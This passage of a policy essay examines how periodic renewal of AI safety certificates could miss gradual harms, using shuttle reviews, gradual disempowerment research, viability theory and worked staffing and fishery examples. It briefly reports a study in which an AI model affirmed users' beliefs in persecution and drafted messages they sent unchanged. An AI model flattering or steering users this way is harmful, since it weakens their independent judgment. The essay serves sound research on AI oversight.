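| Shuttle flight review | The next flight | Before every launch | In practice, damage on earlier flights | The launch waits, unless somebody grants a waiver |
| US 510(k) clearance | A new or significantly changed device | Before sale, with no expiry date | An earlier device | The maker can't sell it on this basis but can try a fuller review |
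| EU certificate | A high-risk AI system | At least every four or five years, and after substantial modification | Requirements of the AI Act | The system cannot stay on the market as certified |
| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model and its safeguards | Before release, with later updates | The developer's own risk criteria, or a reference model for reduced checks | The developer withholds, restricts or withdraws the model |

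The shuttle review was by far the most frequent of these, so frequency alone gives little protection. Frequent review may even have made the drift worse, because reviewers had only one flight's worth of new damage to consider each time and the next launch was always a few weeks away.

### How often to review a fast-changing technology

A long interval has the opposite weakness. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best AI systems can complete doubles every four months. At an annual review, the best systems could then complete tasks eight times as long as at the previous review. Over a four-year certificate, task length would double twelve times, increasing by a factor of about 4,000. The trend is unlikely to continue that regularly, but a reviewer can't assume that capabilities will change little between reviews.

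If developers leave a certified system alone, it is mostly the surroundings that change, as attackers get better tools and people connect the system to newer ones. The system itself does not become eight times more capable. Auditing a company annually is harder, because it may have released several new models since the last audit. Reviews triggered by a set increase in capability, such as each doubling, would happen three times a year at this rate and less often if progress slowed. They depend on measuring capability well, so a calendar date is still useful as a backstop.

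Automation could make reviews much more frequent. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that a certification process that takes several years can't work for developers who deploy new models every week or even every day. Zhao proposes attaching a machine-readable claim to each model, dataset and tool. Each claim records the property tested, the test conditions, the result and a digital fingerprint of the exact version. When developers combine the parts, a program works out which claims still apply and blocks the release if those claims do not meet a fixed policy.

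One rule for combining models gives the combined system the lowest of their scores. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, the system gets 0.6. This is a cautious way to assign a score, but it doesn't prove that the system is that robust, because a combination can fail in ways that neither model does alone. Zhao demonstrates the idea with a prototype and a system that looks up documents before it answers, so how well it would work for a large developer is not yet known.

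In one example, the policy requires a model to score above 0.95 for resisting attempts to get round its safeguards. A program that enforced this threshold at every release would prevent gradual drift, but it would not stop somebody from lowering the threshold to 0.93 when an important release scored 0.94. NASA's launch constraint was also a fixed rule, and one manager could both impose and waive it.

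A renewal scheme can make this harder by separating those powers. The people who need the release should not be able to change the threshold, and the next certificate should list every change and waiver since the first one. Before Challenger's launch, such a list would have shown NASA's top-level reviewers that NASA had reclassified a joint as a single point of failure and waived a design rule, that a flight had exceeded a supposed maximum by 90%, and that the resulting constraint had been waived six times. They might still have approved the launch, but they could not have treated it as a routine renewal.

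## Societal harms for which no safe region can be defined

NASA's reviewers tolerated more and more damage, but nobody disputed that losing a crew would be a disaster. AI could cause some harms without any event that everyone would call an accident. For example, a society could come to depend on AI systems it can't replace, or citizens could lose their influence over their government. Defining an invariant set for such harms would require listing the acceptable political and economic conditions and showing that suitable policies could maintain them forever. Renewal looks attractive here because it seems to require much less.

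### Acceptable steps that add up to an irreversible loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power. Ammann, who defended short windows for Guaranteed Safe AI, is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people's interests at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people. A government funded by taxes on wages does better if its citizens are productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

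If AI does most of the work, companies and states no longer depend on people. Companies that leave decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. People might even become richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities.

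Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. Suppose automation eliminates most wages and the government replaces them with payments funded by a tax on AI profits. People's incomes are safe, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* adds that each such remedy is reasonable on its own but puts more strain on whichever system has to keep people in power. A verifier who checked incomes every quarter would correctly certify them as safe without detecting that people had become more dependent on the state.

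*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic, argues that the owners of AI would still receive the income from it, and that the leaders of a few states and companies would have strong reasons to keep control and truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it. The critic guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it matters less for renewing certificates, because most people could permanently lose their influence even if a few leaders kept control.

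The critic also asks why society can't deal with such problems as they emerge, since a slow process gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. The case for renewal depends on the same hope, which is justified only if people notice the problem while a remedy can still work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the risk worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests and strikes. He is right that people are unlikely to stay passive, but his historical examples don't show that resistance succeeds in time. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated surveillance and security forces to make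 protest less effective later.

### Why nobody can draw the boundary

People disagree about which outcomes are acceptable. According to the critic's notes, handing decisions over to aligned AI could be very good, and refusing could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss if humanity can no longer direct its own resources, even if living standards don't fall. The same future could therefore be safe under one specification and catastrophic under another, and no measurement would settle which is right.

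Many of the relevant variables also change slowly, and most of these go unmeasured. Labour's share of the US economy is an exception. It has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. But there is no comparable record of how many major business decisions AI systems make, or of how well citizens can still understand the law. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring both, using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to the second. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point, and they list the thresholds beyond which people could not regain their influence as an open research question.

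Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, made a start with individual users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for patterns such as the assistant confirming a user's belief in being persecuted, or writing personal messages that the user apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to disempower the user, but such potential became more common over time. Users also gave higher ratings to interactions with more of it, so a regulator who relied on customer satisfaction would be misled. It would take many further steps to get from what could happen to a person in a conversation to a measure of citizens' influence over a state.

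Another difficulty is that people react to predictions about themselves. Jedlička gives the standard example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money, causing it to fail. Safety certificates could have similar effects. If a regulator publicly refused to renew the certificate of an AI system that many banks use, the refusal might start a run. A certificate stating that a country could still manage without AI would give everyone a reason to stop practising how to work without it. A world model of a society, unlike one of a bridge, would have to include how people respond to the certificate, which depends partly on how they expect others to respond.

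### A service that can no longer do without AI

An example with invented numbers shows how a series of true certificates can lead to this kind of dependence. When a public service introduces an AI system, all its staff can still run the service without it. The share who can do so then falls by 3% each quarter, so after $n$ quarters it is $0.97^n$. The service needs a share of at least 60% to cope with a failure of the AI system. Retraining can stop the decline, but the share keeps falling for eight quarters after retraining starts.

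Every quarter, a verifier certifies that the share will still be at least 60% when the quarter ends.

| Quarter | Share at the end | Certificate for this quarter | If retraining starts at the end of this quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 88.5% | True | The share stays above 60% |
| 8 | 78.4% | True | The share stops falling at 61.4% |
| 9 | 76.0% | True | The share falls to 59.6% |
| 16 | 61.4% | True | Far too late |
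| 17 | 59.6% | Refused | Far too late |

The share first drops below 60% after 17 quarters, but the last chance to prevent this is at the end of quarter 8, when more than 75% of the staff can still do the job. The eight certificates for quarters 9 to 16 are all true, but by then the drop can no longer be prevented. Throughout those two years, managers would see nothing wrong in the figures they check.

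This example is much simpler than a real society. It has one variable, an agreed limit, a steady decline and a remedy that is known to work, so anyone can calculate the deadline. Even for a single medical skill, the Polish endoscopy study could not show whether the decline it found would continue.

### The four premises applied to society

The renewal argument assumes that a verifier can establish safety over a short window even when it can't do so without a time limit. This is probably true of slow social changes, mostly because so little happens in three months. In the staffing example, somebody who knew nothing about the service could predict "no violation this quarter" and be right sixteen times in a row. A three-month certificate for such a change is therefore easy to get but provides very little information.

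The premise about fallbacks is harder to defend. A society's fallbacks are its voters, courts, unions and trained workers, and gradual disempowerment would weaken them, whereas a car's brakes don't get weaker because the driver hasn't needed them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process may undermine the usual ways of correcting course.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments must pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. It cites as evidence states that live on oil income, including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. They are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their citizens can be fairly prosperous and still have little say in government.

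Each certificate covers one system, but the harm comes from many organisations acting separately, so the certificates do not limit the total risk. Suppose a country has 1,000 employers of equal size. Each could truthfully certify that automating all its work would cut national employment by no more than 0.1%, yet together they could eliminate every job. Somebody would need to set a limit for the whole country and divide it among the employers, which no certificate for an individual system does.

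Finally, the specification has to remain adequate. The people who revise a specification for society live inside the system it covers, unlike those who revise one for a car or a power grid, and Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want. After twenty years with AI, people might approve a looser specification because they no longer miss what they have lost, much as NASA's reviewers came to accept eroded O-rings. A fixed baseline prevented that kind of drift in engineering, but it is harder to defend in politics because a change in values can also be an improvement. People in 1850, for example, might have written a specification that ruled out votes for women.

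### What fisheries and climate research have done without a full model

Researchers who study fisheries, forests and the climate have used viability theory, the mathematics behind the viability kernel, to work on some of the same difficulties. Even a crude model can be informative. Suppose a fish stock grows by 20% a year before the catch. A town needs to catch at least 10,000 tonnes a year, and biologists want the stock never to fall below 20,000 tonnes.

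The stock can support that catch forever if it is at least 50,000 tonnes, because 20% of 50,000 is 10,000. At 45,000 tonnes it shrinks slowly at first, then faster, and falls below the biologists' limit of 20,000 tonnes in the tenth year, so annual certificates would be true for nine years. But if the town stops fishing for the first year, the stock grows to 54,000 tonnes and can support the catch permanently. The model leaves out prices, ocean currents and politics, but it shows that the town should watch for the stock falling below 50,000 tonnes instead of 20,000.

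*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) gives a finer classification of states, based on whether a system can stay acceptable, whether this takes continual intervention, and whether it can reach somewhere safer. The paper illustrates the classification with simple models from climate science, ecology and economics. The main regions follow, in a slightly different version that researchers later defined using viability kernels.

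| Region | What is possible from there |
| --- | --- |
| Shelter | The system stays acceptable forever without intervention |
| Glade | Intervention can bring it to a shelter, and it stays acceptable on the way |
| Lake | Continual intervention can keep it acceptable forever, but it can reach a shelter only by way of unacceptable states |
| Backwater | Continual intervention can keep it acceptable forever, but it can't reach a shelter |
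| Trench | It can never become acceptable again |

That version comes from *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017), which applies it to a model of the world with only three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and knowledge about renewable energy. A state is acceptable if carbon dioxide is below about 450 parts per million and world output is above its level in 2000. In the model, governments can slow economic growth or halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels.

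Based on data from around 2015, the model places the world in a lake. Governments could stay within both limits forever by permanently restraining growth. Or they could promote renewable energy, exceed the carbon limit for a while, and reach a shelter where renewables are so cheap that no further policy is necessary. The world can't stay in this part of the lake indefinitely, so governments have a deadline for choosing, which an annual check of carbon and output would not reveal.

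Under this classification, a society that is safe only because regulators keep checking AI systems and stopping the bad ones is at best in a lake or a backwater. It stays safe for as long as the regulators do their work, whereas in a shelter it would stay safe without them. If the regulators lose their funding or independence, the society has no protection.

The climate results are fragile, however. Without intervention, the model's fossil-fuel economy settles just above the carbon limit, so the backwater exists only if governments can reduce the basic growth rate from 3% to below about 2.95%. The results also depend on the limit Kittel and colleagues chose. Earth scientists had proposed 350 parts per million, with a zone of uncertainty up to 450, and the actual concentration was already about 400. Under the 350 limit, the world would have been in an unacceptable state from the start.

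*On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries* (Mathias, 2017) uses viability theory to compare climate policies that start in 2010, 2025 and 2035. The carbon stock is easier to control early than late, so after a delay, governments can achieve less with the same effort.

Climate research has advantages over research on political power. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide for decades, and publishing a forecast doesn't change how it behaves. The regions are still useful for asking whether a society could return to a safer condition, how long it has to decide, and whether its safety depends on constant effort, but nobody can yet calculate the answers for political power.

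### Certifying recoverability

Even if people cannot define everything that is acceptable, they may agree on one acceptable condition, such as a hospital's ability to run as it did before it introduced AI. A verifier could then certify that the hospital can still return to that condition. In viability theory, a target's *capture basin* is the set of states from which a system can reach it. If the target is invariant and the way back passes only through acceptable states, the target works like a terminal set, and nobody has to map the whole boundary of the acceptable region.

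In the staffing example, the share must be high enough to stay at 60% or more through eight quarters of retraining. It therefore has to be at least

$$\frac{0.60}{0.97^8} \approx 76.6\%$$

The share is 78.4% at the end of quarter 8 and would fall to 76.0% a quarter later without retraining. A verifier using this limit would refuse the certificate for quarter 9, and the managers would still have time to act.

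The drawback is that refusals come while the service is working well and most staff are still capable. Managers would have to pay for retraining to prevent a problem more than two years away, and they would be tempted to question the calculation. Someone also has to know how long recovery takes, which is hard to establish without trying it. Going back may also be impossible by the time the hospital wants to do it. For example, its suppliers may by then accept orders only from AI systems.

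### Keeping a margin on what can be measured

The limit of 76.6% assumes that the decline and the retraining time are known exactly. Small errors make a large difference.

| Decline per quarter | Quarters of retraining | Lowest share at which retraining can start | Last quarter to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8 | 76.6% | 8 |
| 4% | 8 | 83.2% | 4 |
| 3% | 12 | 86.5% | 4 |
| 4% | 12 | 97.9% | 0 |

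Managers who could not rule out the last row would have to start retraining on the day they introduced the AI system. A margin wide enough for this much uncertainty removes most of the savings from letting people's skills lapse. The uncertainty is far greater in national politics, where a wide enough margin might forbid nearly everything.

Margins also work only if the indicator continues to measure what it was meant to measure. If a manager's budget depends on the share of capable staff, the manager may count everyone who has attended a one-day course as capable. Unannounced drills would be harder to manipulate than training records, but more disruptive.

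### Forbidding irreversible steps

Regulators could instead let organisations do anything within a window except take steps that nobody could undo. The staffing service, for example, would not be allowed to scrap its old software or close its last training course. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting how much property AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Such rules don't require a model of the whole society.

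But many irreversible changes are made up of steps that could each be reversed. In the staffing example, a manager could retrain any one person who had lost a skill. Jedlička points out that societies often get locked into a technology through routine, sunk costs and the need to coordinate with others. The rule would therefore have to limit the total change since a fixed date as well as each step. The rule could also cause harm, because refusing a step can be irreversible too, for instance if patients die waiting for a treatment that AI could have provided.

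Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value people forgo under such limits, the stronger the incentive to get around them.

### Limiting the scale of deployment

Recovery may be possible for one organisation but not for all of them at once. Suppose 100 hospitals are in the position described in the staffing example, and there are only enough instructors to retrain staff at 25 hospitals at a time. If the first group starts immediately, the second finishes at quarter 16, just in time. The third finishes at quarter 24, when its share has fallen to 48%. Only half of the hospitals can recover in time, although each hospital's plan would work if it were the only one retraining.

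If regulators allowed the AI system in only 50 hospitals, all 50 could recover. The other 50 would keep their skilled staff, and researchers could compare the two groups to learn how the system affects people's abilities. But patients in the hospitals without the system would go without its benefits, perhaps for years.

Jedlička expects countries' different laws and institutions to produce different speeds of adoption, which might preserve some of this variety without any agreement. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, and warn that countries that hold back may lose out to those that don't, until the most powerful economies are the ones whose people have the least influence. Limiting scale requires less knowledge of how a society works than certifying recoverability does, but much more cooperation between rivals.
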